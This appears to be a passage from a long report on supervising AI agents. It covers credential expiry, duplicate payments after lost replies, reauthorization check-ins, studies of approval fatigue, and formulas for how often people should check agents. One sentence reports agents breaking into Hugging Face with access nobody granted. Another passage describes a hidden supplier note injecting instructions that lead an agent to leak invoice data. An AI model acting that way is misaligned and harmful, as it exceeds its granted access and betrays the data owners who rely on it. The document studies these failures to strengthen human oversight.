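The refusals were correct because the server could not distinguish an owner using an old credential from a thief using it. The commands stayed in the queue, so the work was not lost, but each command was valid for only two minutes. If a credential expires at three in the morning, a queued command could lapse before anyone wakes up.

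Losing authority does less harm at some points in a task than at others. In another *Nexus* experiment, an agent had to read a file and then write a result. The experimenters withdrew its permission once the read was in the queue. In all six runs, the agent finished the read but the system blocked the write, so there was no output file to clean up.

Interrupting the merger of the haulage firm's two records would leave a worse mess. If the credential expires after the agent has copied the 400 invoices but before it cancels the originals, the agent no longer has permission to finish the merge or reverse it. Reserving steps for clean-up doesn't help if the accounting service rejects them. The credential should therefore outlast the task cap by at least as long as the clean-up takes. For example, the program could start no new work after 17:40 and let the credential expire at 18:00. Or the company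 could issue a short-lived clean-up credential that only allows the agent to complete or reverse changes it has already begun.

### Paying twice after a lost reply

A timeout means that no reply arrived in time, but the action may still have succeeded. If the bank pays a supplier £4,000 and the connection fails before the agent receives confirmation, an agent that tries again may pay another £4,000.

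*Nexus* tests this problem directly. A phone pressed a button on command, and a separate log counted the presses. In six runs, the experimenters discarded the phone's report before it reached the server. The phone had pressed the button each time, but the server still listed all six commands as running. When the experimenters sent a new command in each run, total presses rose from 6 to 12, and the original commands stayed unresolved.

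Expiring authority creates more opportunities for this mistake, because a limit can cut off an agent between sending a request and receiving the answer. When the manager renews its authority, the new run finds an invoice with no recorded payment. Some frameworks can repeat an action even when no reply is lost. In Khan's probes, both versions of LangGraph restarted the interrupted step after a person approved it, so anything the step had done before the pause happened again, which could include making a payment.

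Keeping a record of completed steps solves part of the problem. In another experiment, an agent crashed after an outside service had carried out a step but before the agent could record it. Six runs without records produced 18 repeated actions. Keeping records reduced that to six, whether a person or the software started the retry. The number fell to zero only when the service itself recognised the repeated request. Every run eventually produced the correct final output, so a manager who checked only the result would have missed the duplicates.

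The phone's software can also keep its own receipt and resend it until the server acknowledges it. In a further test with this change, the phone completed all eight commands with one press each. But it did not start another command until the server had acknowledged the receipt. When acknowledgements went missing, the next command took about 7.4 seconds instead of 0.7.

For payments, the agent should send an identifier that stays the same across retries, and the bank should return the original result if it receives that identifier again. An identifier based on the supplier and invoice number would stay the same in a new run, unlike one that the software generates for each attempt. SoundGate recognises repeats only within a single run, so the bank or the accounting service has to catch a payment that a new run tries again after the manager has renewed the agent's authority.

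### What a six o'clock deadline has to cover

Suppose the manager ends the agent's authority at six on Friday. This could mean that the bank accepts no new instructions from the agent after six, or that no more money leaves the account because of anything the agent did earlier. An expired token can block new instructions, but to keep the money from leaving, the bank must cancel payments it has already accepted. The manager may not want that, since the company still owes its suppliers the money.

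A reasonable rule would let the bank make payments that the agent had properly scheduled before six, up to a stated date, and stop everything else. To enforce it, the company would have to put the deadline on queued messages, reservations and automatic retries as well as on the token. Each service would have to check the deadline when it completes an action, because a check on arrival would miss work that waits in a queue. Delegated agents and any scheduler that could start a new run would need the same deadline.

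These measures cover only the access that the company knows it has given. Expiry does not limit an agent that acquires access nobody granted it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the incident.

At five past six, the manager should be able to see what happened to each payment. The list might show 29 completed payments, four scheduled for the following week, one cancelled reservation and one payment the bank has not confirmed. Someone should resolve the unconfirmed payment before the agent gets a new credential, because otherwise the next run may pay that supplier again.

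## Whether a periodic check-in is a real decision

Once someone has resolved the unconfirmed payment, the manager can renew the agent's authority by clicking "continue". The time limit means the manager is asked again whether the agent should continue, but they may still approve it without reading anything.

The question usually arrives as a check-in, a scheduled point at which the agent reports to a person. A check-in is blocking if the agent must wait for an answer. It amounts to reauthorization only if four conditions hold:

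1. The person learns what has changed since the last approval.
2. The person has the time and skill to judge it.
3. The person can refuse at a bearable cost.
4. If the person doesn't answer, the agent stops.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. A manager who reads "2,300 invoices processed" has received a report but learned nothing that helps them decide whether to renew the agent's authority. A report that said "Eleven suppliers changed their bank details, and IT replaced the model" would be more useful, if the manager could tell which of those changes were suspicious.

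According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), someone who approves an agent's actions has to judge each one as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended outcomes, and keep in mind the agent's plan, goals and earlier actions. The paper argues that current interfaces aren't designed to help people hold that much in memory.

A manager needs more than a "decline" button to refuse to renew an agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says that a person must be able to reject or change a plan, pause the work, revoke credentials and restore a safe state. Even with all of these abilities, refusing may be impractical for reasons outside the software. If the company's only bookkeeper left in the spring and 40 suppliers expect payment on Friday, the manager will renew the agent whatever the report contains.

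The last condition concerns what happens when no one responds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agent platforms on which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, when Claude Code runs unattended with no permission mode set, it denies calls that need approval unless the user has arranged for them in advance, for example with an allow rule.

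Stopping an agent when its owner doesn't answer a check-in deals with an absent owner. It does much less about an owner who is present but in a hurry, because it gives them a reason to respond but no reason to review the request carefully.

### Three check-ins that fall short

The table applies the conditions to three common arrangements.

| Check-in | Learns what has changed | Has time and skill | Can refuse | Silence means stop |
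|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt that users click through | Rarely | Rarely enough time | Usually | Yes |
| A weekly summary nobody opens | No | Never tested | Nothing to refuse | No |
| One manager renewing 200 agents at once | In outline at best | No | Doubtful | Depends on the settings |

With a click-through prompt, the agent waits until the user answers, and refusing a single action normally causes little disruption. But the prompt often shows too little for the user to judge the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products display a raw command on one line, the format that gives the user the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, actions went ahead under automatic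 approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

The agent carries on whether or not anyone reads the weekly summary, so the summary isn't a request. The company could make the agent stop on Monday until the manager opens the summary and answers. The agent would then no longer continue by default, but the summary itself would be no more informative. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a concise result can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred. If the summary says "Reconciled 412 invoices and updated nine supplier records", one of those nine updates might be a change of bank details that sends the haulage firm's money to a thief.

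A manager who spends five minutes on each of 200 agents would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to renew them all. With only an hour, the manager would have 18 seconds per agent and would probably renew them in bulk. Refusing a renewal is also risky, because the manager may not know which departments rely on that agent. If unanswered renewals lapse and all the agents are due on the same day, missing the deadline would stop 200 jobs at once, and someone would probably then switch on automatic renewal. Spreading the dates over a quarter would reduce the load to about three renewals per working day, but the company would still need somebody who understood all 200 jobs.

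### The argument from fatigue

Asking more often looks like a way to get more oversight. The argument from fatigue says that it can have the opposite effect:

1. The more prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each one. This is habituation.
2. People who pay less attention detect fewer bad requests.
3. Past some frequency, the loss of attention outweighs the extra chances to catch something.
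4. Beyond that frequency, more check-ins mean less oversight.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. With more prompts, a reviewer can catch a smaller share of the bad actions shown but still catch more in total, and the reviewer will miss any bad action that triggers no prompt. The argument therefore depends on how steeply attention falls and on which prompts a company would remove.

A high approval rate also doesn't settle whether a periodic check-in is a real decision. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful reviewer will approve 97. The evidence has to include what reviewers do with the other three.

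### Warnings and logins

Some support for the first premise comes from general research on how people respond to prompts, much of which predates today's agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) summarises the main results. Few phone users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. People accepted consent dialogs by rule of thumb when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Browser warnings varied greatly in effectiveness, depending on their design. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites further work in which people became habituated to repeated security warnings and paid less attention to them.

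These findings make habituation to agents' prompts likely, but a company can't use the findings to predict how quickly it will happen. Agents' requests vary more than browser certificate warnings do, so people might stay alert for longer. The requests are also harder to judge, because the evidence against one may be several steps earlier in the agent's work.

Logins are the other familiar form of periodic renewal, and US guidance sets intervals for them. The final fourth revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (July 2025) defines three levels of login security. For the middle level, it requires a definite limit on session length and recommends at most 24 hours, or one hour without activity. NIST's earlier *Authenticator Assurance Levels* was stricter, requiring people to log in again at least every 12 hours and after 30 minutes without activity.

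Borrowing these intervals for agents would be a mistake, because NIST says the purpose of a repeated login is to confirm that the person is still there. A finance manager who logs in every working day proves their presence about 250 times a year without once deciding whether the agent should continue. The guidelines also forbid services from treating an access token as a sign that the person is present, because the token may remain valid long after the person has left, as when an agent runs overnight on a manager's token.

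### How often people approve what agents ask

Measurements from AI agents have become available only recently. Users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later post, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the share at 97 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of plans. This is some evidence that people still exercise judgement when the question is worth asking, although they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach rather than because they see a danger.

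Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to see how people respond to a bad request. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

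That fall is what we would expect from fatigue, and it is the most direct measurement of the effect in an agent. It should be read with caution because Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt, so testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. The company also published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which stopped 89 per cent of the same commands.

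About 83 per cent of testers approved the dangerous command when they had seen few prompts, which is more troubling than the decline during the session. Some may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their daily work, and none had their own files at stake. Still, fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. With half as many prompts, reviewers would still catch only roughly one dangerous command in six.

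### What people miss when they do look

Missing information explains part of this. Hossain and colleagues tested it on a problem that could easily arise in the supplier accounts. A user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

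The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
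| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last screen's advantage over the full log was small enough to be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers with either screen approved 7 of 30 requests. Reviewers also took about twice as long with the better screens as with the short description, which took them 16 seconds, close to what the manager of 200 agents could spare for each one. The results would probably be worse in real work, where few reviewers expect half of all requests to be unsafe.

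Skill matters too. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 36 people used a coding agent for short Python tasks. Some of the agent's solutions contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. Beginners succeeded 17 per cent of the time, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. How much people used agents in everyday life made no measurable difference.

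Participants usually didn't realize they had missed the defect, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 attempts that missed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught a defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair.

A better display can even increase overconfidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of 12 people each on an agent that operates a web browser. Their final display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A monthly report that describes an orderly procedure might reassure a finance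 manager in the same way.

### Approvals over several months

Periodic renewal takes place over months, so an experiment of an hour or less is an imperfect guide to it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last.

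Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. The reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents' code was good. They may have had too much to review, since the median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Or they may have stopped looking closely. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

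The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because better code also needs fewer comments. The study did not measure code quality, and the companies updated their agents during the period. It shows that scrutiny declined with experience, but not that reviewers let more defects through.

Practitioners describe both growing tired of permission requests and choosing which ones to check closely. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 per cent said they approved by default, and 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6 per cent reported looking more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If these reports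 are accurate, people give more attention to riskier requests, which is sensible as long as they recognise which requests are risky.

### Whether fewer prompts mean more oversight

If the frequency of prompts were the main problem, people who see fewer prompts should refuse more of the bad ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests this. Its 113 participants, who did not work in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a £20 airport lounge pass.

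In one study, people who had to approve every action allowed 40 per cent of the unrequested ones (96 of 238), while 94 per cent of the required actions went ahead. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model had screened out the rest, and allowed 46 per cent. A third group set their own rules in advance, saw about 11 prompts, and allowed 67 per cent of the unrequested actions that reached them.

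Fewer prompts did not make these people stricter. The comparison with the third group is loose, since its members saw prompts only for the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, and Yan recruited some of them after random assignment had ended. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone. At this low frequency, people seem to have approved extra actions because they looked helpful. In the group asked to approve every action, 88 per cent allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21 per cent allowed a public post about the trip.

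Adding check-ins can help when a task has very few. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise agents and correct the agents' mistakes, once with confirmations during the task and once with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54 per cent less time with the intermediate confirmations, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. The experiment measured time and preference, so it doesn't show how many dangerous actions people would have caught.

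Frequent prompts can also reduce oversight even when users haven't become habituated to them, because users switch them off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62 per cent of users had at some time bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An owner who has to renew an agent every morning has the same temptation and may ask the IT department for automatic renewal.

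The fatigue argument is therefore plausible for coding prompts, since people may see dozens in a session. None of these studies tested weekly or monthly renewals, which are more likely to fail because the person lacks information, time or a practical way to refuse than because of fatigue.

### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Experiments show what people miss, but not how they choose to supervise an agent in their own work. In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements from interactive Claude Code sessions. It timed each turn, from when the agent started working until it finished or asked a question, or until the user interrupted it.

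The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It rose smoothly across the releases of new models, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. After mid-January it fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled.

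Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around ten sessions.

The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it sought approval before acting. The agent starts these check-ins when it is uncertain, rather than at fixed intervals. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

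A separate sample, of tool calls by customers' own agents, suggests that people are less involved in more complex tasks. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

The study covers one company's models, and the figures on experience come from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Programmers can test code before releasing it, which a finance manager can't do with a payment. Because manual approval was the default, part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect people discovering the setting. The experienced users were also unusual, because the analysis by experience included only people who had joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached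 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent had presumably stopped using it long before reaching that number.

### Approving less, or watching more

These figures could mean that users tire of approving each action, stop reviewing and let the agent run. On this reading, the extra interruptions don't show vigilance. Anthropic itself notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway. The reasons it lists for interruptions also lend this reading some support. Only 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct or inform the agent in about 3 of every 100 turns.

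Anthropic prefers the other reading, that users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also interprets the figures as showing that oversight changes form rather than disappearing. The survey by Salerno and colleagues fits this account, since 69.2 per cent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents at work. But many respondents also admitted to growing less careful, and an average can hide the fact that some users watch closely while others have stopped looking.

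Interruption counts can't show which interpretation is right, because they record activity and not whether anyone caught a mistake. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish between how careful people think they are, what they visibly do, and whether they find the fault. In their experiment, people who caught a silent defect spent 62 per cent of the time without typing, against 43 per cent for those who missed it. Much of that careful reading would not have appeared in a log of interruptions. The following measurements would be more informative.

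| What to measure | If users abandon review | If users move to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless planted errors caught under automatic approval, on equally hard tasks | Fewer as users gain experience | As many or more |
| Time from the agent's error to the interruption | Long, or no interruption | Short, often before any harm |
| Interruptions by the same person with and without automatic approval | No more with it than without | More with it |
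| Reasons for interrupting | Mostly delays and changes of mind | Mostly the agent's errors |

The planted errors matter most, because the other measures can rise without anyone catching more errors. Researchers would need to follow the same users over time, so that users who quit don't distort the comparison.

If people who approve each command catch only about one dangerous command in seven, as in the August experiment, users who stop approving commands lose less protection than one might expect. But monitoring isn't necessarily effective either, because a monitor has to notice the bad action among many others, with no prompt pointing to it.

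Even successful monitoring differs from reauthorization, because a monitored agent keeps running if nobody responds, while an agent that needs reauthorization stops. Monitoring may catch a wrong payment sooner than a monthly renewal would, but it can't stop an agent whose owner has left the company.

### A renewal the manager could refuse

For the supplier accounts, the company could build the monthly renewal around the four conditions. The request would list what had changed since the last renewal, such as new suppliers, new bank details or a different model. Like the handover at a task cap, it would draw on the program's logs and quote the manager's original restrictions. It would state the practical effect of these changes, for example that the agent can now pay 11 bank accounts it couldn't pay in March.

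The person who answers the check-in should know the suppliers and have time set aside for the review. They should be able to renew the agent's right to read invoices without renewing its right to pay. Someone should also be ready to make urgent payments by hand, because otherwise refusing renewal would be too disruptive to be a practical option. If nobody answers by the deadline, the agent should start no new payments.

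The company can then test whether anyone reads the list. Once or twice a year, it could add a fictitious change of bank details, with no real payment behind it, and see whether the manager asks about it. Telling managers the result might also help. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice could account for some of the gain. Any added alertness may also be brief. Participants caught 12 of 24 defects straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

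A manager who renews the agent's authority without questioning the planted bank account has not reviewed the changes. The company should then shorten the list of changes, allow more time to review it, or give the decision to someone who knows the suppliers better.

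## How often a person should check

A manager who reads the list of changes carefully still has to decide how often to read it. Checking more often takes more of the manager's time but catches errors sooner. Reliability engineers have studied this trade-off for decades, because some equipment can fail without anyone noticing. A hospital's standby generator, for example, may break weeks before the power cut that reveals the fault.

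### The square-root formula

The standard model appears in *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Toshio Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*. A machine fails at a random moment, and its owner discovers the failure only at the next check. Each check has a fixed cost, and so does each hour the failure goes undiscovered.

To apply the model to an agent, suppose that one check costs *c*, the agent makes *r* errors per hour, an unnoticed error does *h* of harm per hour, and *T* hours pass between checks. Checking then costs *c*/*T* per hour. An error happens on average halfway between two checks and goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours, so the total cost per hour is

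*c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

Longer intervals make checking cheaper and errors more expensive. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

A shop can use the same formula to find the best time between stock orders by replacing the cost of a check with the cost of placing an order.

Suppose a check costs $10 of the manager's time, the agent makes one error every 50 hours on average, and an error costs $100 for every hour it goes unnoticed. The formula then gives an interval of about 3.2 hours between checks.

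| Time between checks | Cost of checking, per hour | Cost of unnoticed errors, per hour | Total per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| 2 hours | $5.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| 3.16 hours | $3.16 | $3.16 | $6.32 |
| 8 hours | $1.25 | $8.00 | $9.25 |
| 24 hours | $0.42 | $24.00 | $24.42 |

The total changes slowly near its lowest point. Checking twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, adds only 25 per cent, so rough estimates are good enough. A manager who thinks the agent makes four times as many errors as it does will check twice as often as necessary, which raises the total by that 25 per cent.

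The formula is an approximation that works when errors are rare within one interval. The textbook's exact condition gives 3.13 hours for these figures, a difference of two minutes. Counting the right costs matters more. For example, if the agent has to wait for an answer, *c* should include the work lost while it waits.

Faster agents need more frequent checks. If an agent works four times as fast with the same error rate per step, it makes four times as many errors per hour, and the best interval between checks halves to 1.6 hours. Each check then covers twice as many steps.

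The model can also be used to estimate how often to renew an agent's authority. In the earlier example, an approval depended on ten facts, each with a 1 per cent chance of changing in any week, so about 0.1 facts change per week on average. If a proper renewal costs $100 of staff time and an outdated approval costs $50 a week, the best interval is about six weeks. Monthly renewal would cost about 7 per cent more than renewing at that interval, and quarterly renewal about 27 per cent more.

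The interval between checks should change with the risk. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* gives a method in which the frequency of checks rises with the square root of the current error rate. If errors are four times as common in the week after the IT department replaces the model, the manager should check twice as often that week. The paper also gives a schedule for when the probability of failure is unknown, which minimizes the largest possible loss.

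### When reviewers miss errors

So far, every check has caught every error. Suppose instead that each check catches an error with probability *d*, regardless of how many earlier checks missed it. The error waits *T*/2 hours on average for its first check. It takes an average of 1/*d* checks to catch it, and each one after the first adds *T* hours. The mean delay is therefore

*T*/2 + *T*(1/*d* − 1) = *T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

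Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, used an equivalent expression to find the best schedule for a fallible inspector. Putting the new delay into the cost formula changes the best interval to

*T* = √(*c*/(*rh*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

A poor reviewer should check more often than a good one, as long as *d* doesn't depend on how often they check. With the illustrative figures, a reviewer who catches half the errors should check every 1.8 hours instead of every 3.2.

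But *d* may well fall as checks become more frequent, since people pay less attention to a prompt they see repeatedly. Suppose a manager checks every four hours and has a 90 per cent chance of catching an error at each check (*d* = 0.9). The mean delay is about 2.4 hours. If switching to hourly checks lowers *d* to 0.25, the mean delay rises to 3.5 hours.

Hourly checking would also cost more. At $10 a check, the total is $17 per hour, compared with $7.39 for checking every four hours. A careless check is presumably quicker, but even at $1 each, hourly checks would bring the total to $8 per hour.

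The interval between checks determines how far attention has to fall before extra checks become harmful. The table shows the detection rate at which each schedule would be as fast as checking every four hours with a 90 per cent detection rate.

| Time between checks | Detection rate needed for a 2.4-hour delay |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | Impossible, since even a perfect reviewer averages 4 hours |
| 4 hours | 90% |
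| 2 hours | 58% |
| 1 hour | 34% |
| 30 minutes | 19% |

Halving the interval between checks speeds up detection if the reviewer's detection rate falls by less than a third, and slows it down if the rate falls by more than half. In between, the result depends on the original rate. A drop of more than half is possible. In Anthropic's test with a dangerous command, refusals were about 70 per cent rarer after 50 prompts than early in a session. But those prompts came in quick succession, so the test doesn't show how a manager would respond to doing two reviews a day instead of one. A company could find out by planting the same kinds of error under both schedules and comparing how many the manager catches.

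Another reason to vary the interval is that reviewers can miss errors. At the start of a task nothing has gone wrong yet, but after a check the agent may have made an error that the reviewer missed. Kaio and Osaki show that the first interval should therefore be longer than the later ones. In one of their examples, where the inspector misses one failure in ten, the best schedule has a first check after 15.1 units of time and further checks every 13.4. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* exactly solves a more general version of the problem, in which checks also take time.

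### Checks during a task with many steps

These formulas assume that an error does the same harm every hour until someone finds it. But in many tasks each step builds on the ones before, so a mistake spoils everything after it and a late check means more work to redo. Zhou and colleagues built a model for such tasks, based on how people deal with agents' mistakes.

Researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents for five tasks. They planned a trip, filled an online shopping cart with pizza ingredients, turned scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, edited an image, and had an agent cook in the video game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of the first task but only the final result of the others. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. Participants found checking every step no more attractive, and one said they would rather do the work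 themselves.

Most people handled errors the same way. They checked whether the final screen matched what they wanted. If it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by examining the steps in order from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They then corrected the agent and waited while it redid everything from that step onwards. People checked the result in all 40 trials, diagnosed a problem in 35 and corrected the agent in 33. In two of the invoice trials, people diagnosed the error but downloaded the agent's file to fix it themselves.

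The model turns this pattern into an expected time. It assumes that each result is clearly right or wrong, that an early mistake makes all later steps wrong, and that a person who confirms a step has thereby confirmed every step before it. Let *V*(*i*) be the shortest expected time to finish the task once a person has confirmed step *i*. If the next check comes at step *j*, the expected time is

*E*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*·*V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*)·[*D*(*m*) + *F*(*m*) + *R*(*m*) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

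Here *C* is the time to confirm step *j*, and *P* is the chance that every step after *i* is right. The sum covers each step *m* that might contain the first error. *Q*(*m*) is the chance that it does, *D*(*m*) is the time to examine the steps up to *m*, *F*(*m*) is the time to tell the agent what to fix, and *R*(*m*) is the time the agent takes to repeat steps *m* to *j*. After a correction, the person can be sure only of the steps before *m*, so the calculation resumes from *m* − 1.

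*V*(*i*) is the smallest value of *E*(*i*, *j*) over all possible next checks. The solver works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and stores the best next check for each step. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the solver runs again on the remaining steps.

The end of the paper's five-step example shows how this works. Each confirmation takes one unit of time, as does examining or repeating a single step. The agent has an 85 per cent chance of getting each of the last two steps right. The solver leaves out the time needed to explain a correction, because the person has to explain it wherever the checks are placed.

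Someone who has confirmed step 4 has only the final check left. With a 15 per cent chance, step 5 is wrong, and the person has to examine it, have it repeated and check again:

*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + *V*(4)), so *V*(4) ≈ 1.53

Now suppose the person has confirmed only step 3 and the agent goes straight to the end. There is a 15 per cent chance that step 4 is wrong, which means examining one step and repeating two. There is a 12.75 per cent chance that step 4 is right and step 5 is wrong, which means examining two steps and repeating one:

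*E*(3, 5) = 1 + 0.15 × (3 + *E*(3, 5)) + 0.1275 × (3 + 1.53), so *E*(3, 5) ≈ 2.39

With a stop at step 4, the expected time is

*E*(3, 4) = 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39) ≈ 2.96

Going straight to the end is therefore better, because it takes about 2.4 units instead of 3.0. The stop adds a confirmation whenever step 4 is right, which happens 85 per cent of the time. It saves one unit of examining or repeating when either step is wrong, which happens about 28 per cent of the time. Stopping would be worthwhile if a confirmation took less than about a third of a unit.

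The best number of checks depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the model's schedule had a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70 per cent of steps or fewer right, but only one check, at the end, when it got 99 per cent right. When some steps were less reliable, the checks clustered around those steps. For the supplier accounts, this would mean checking soon after the agent merges two suppliers' records and rarely while it matches routine invoices.

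### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. They used simulated agents with a fixed speed and accuracy, so that only the timing of the checks would differ. Each person did three kinds of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Both versions contained an error at the same point. Each person also did one task without an error, so that they wouldn't expect a mistake every time.

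| Task | Steps | Chance that each step is right | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.54 per cent, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. Most of the benefit came when the agent made its mistake early, where the checks shortened the task by about 29 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for mistakes in the middle. When the mistake came late, the checks made the task 4.5 per cent longer.

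These savings apply only to runs that contain an error. At the accuracies in the table, about a third of runs would contain no errors, and intermediate checks can only slow those runs down, so the average saving over all runs would be smaller. Today's agents are more reliable than the simulated ones, so the number of checks recommended under the same model would now be lower.

The saving was mostly in the agent's time, which made up 78 per cent of the total. People spent more time confirming when there were intermediate checks. Intermediate checks therefore suit someone who watches the agent and waits for it to finish. A finance manager who does other work in the meantime might prefer one long interruption to three short ones, even if the agent takes longer.

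The participants compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end. They didn't try checking every step or at regular intervals, or letting the agent ask when it was uncertain. The experiment shows that some checks in the middle were better than none, but it doesn't show that people need a solver to decide when to check.

A simulation in the paper suggests that the placement of checks matters little. Zhou and colleagues compared their model's schedule with random ones that ranged from about one check per task to one at every step. Schedules with very few or very many checks took longer. The best random schedule used the same number of checks as the model's and was only slightly slower. A company that gets the number roughly right probably gets most of the benefit.

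### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The square-root formula gives equal intervals between checks because it assumes a constant error rate. Using METR's data on tasks that take people different lengths of time, Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents fail in roughly this way. In the model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing, called the hazard, in each further minute of the task. As in METR's time horizon, these are minutes of a person's time, not the agent's.

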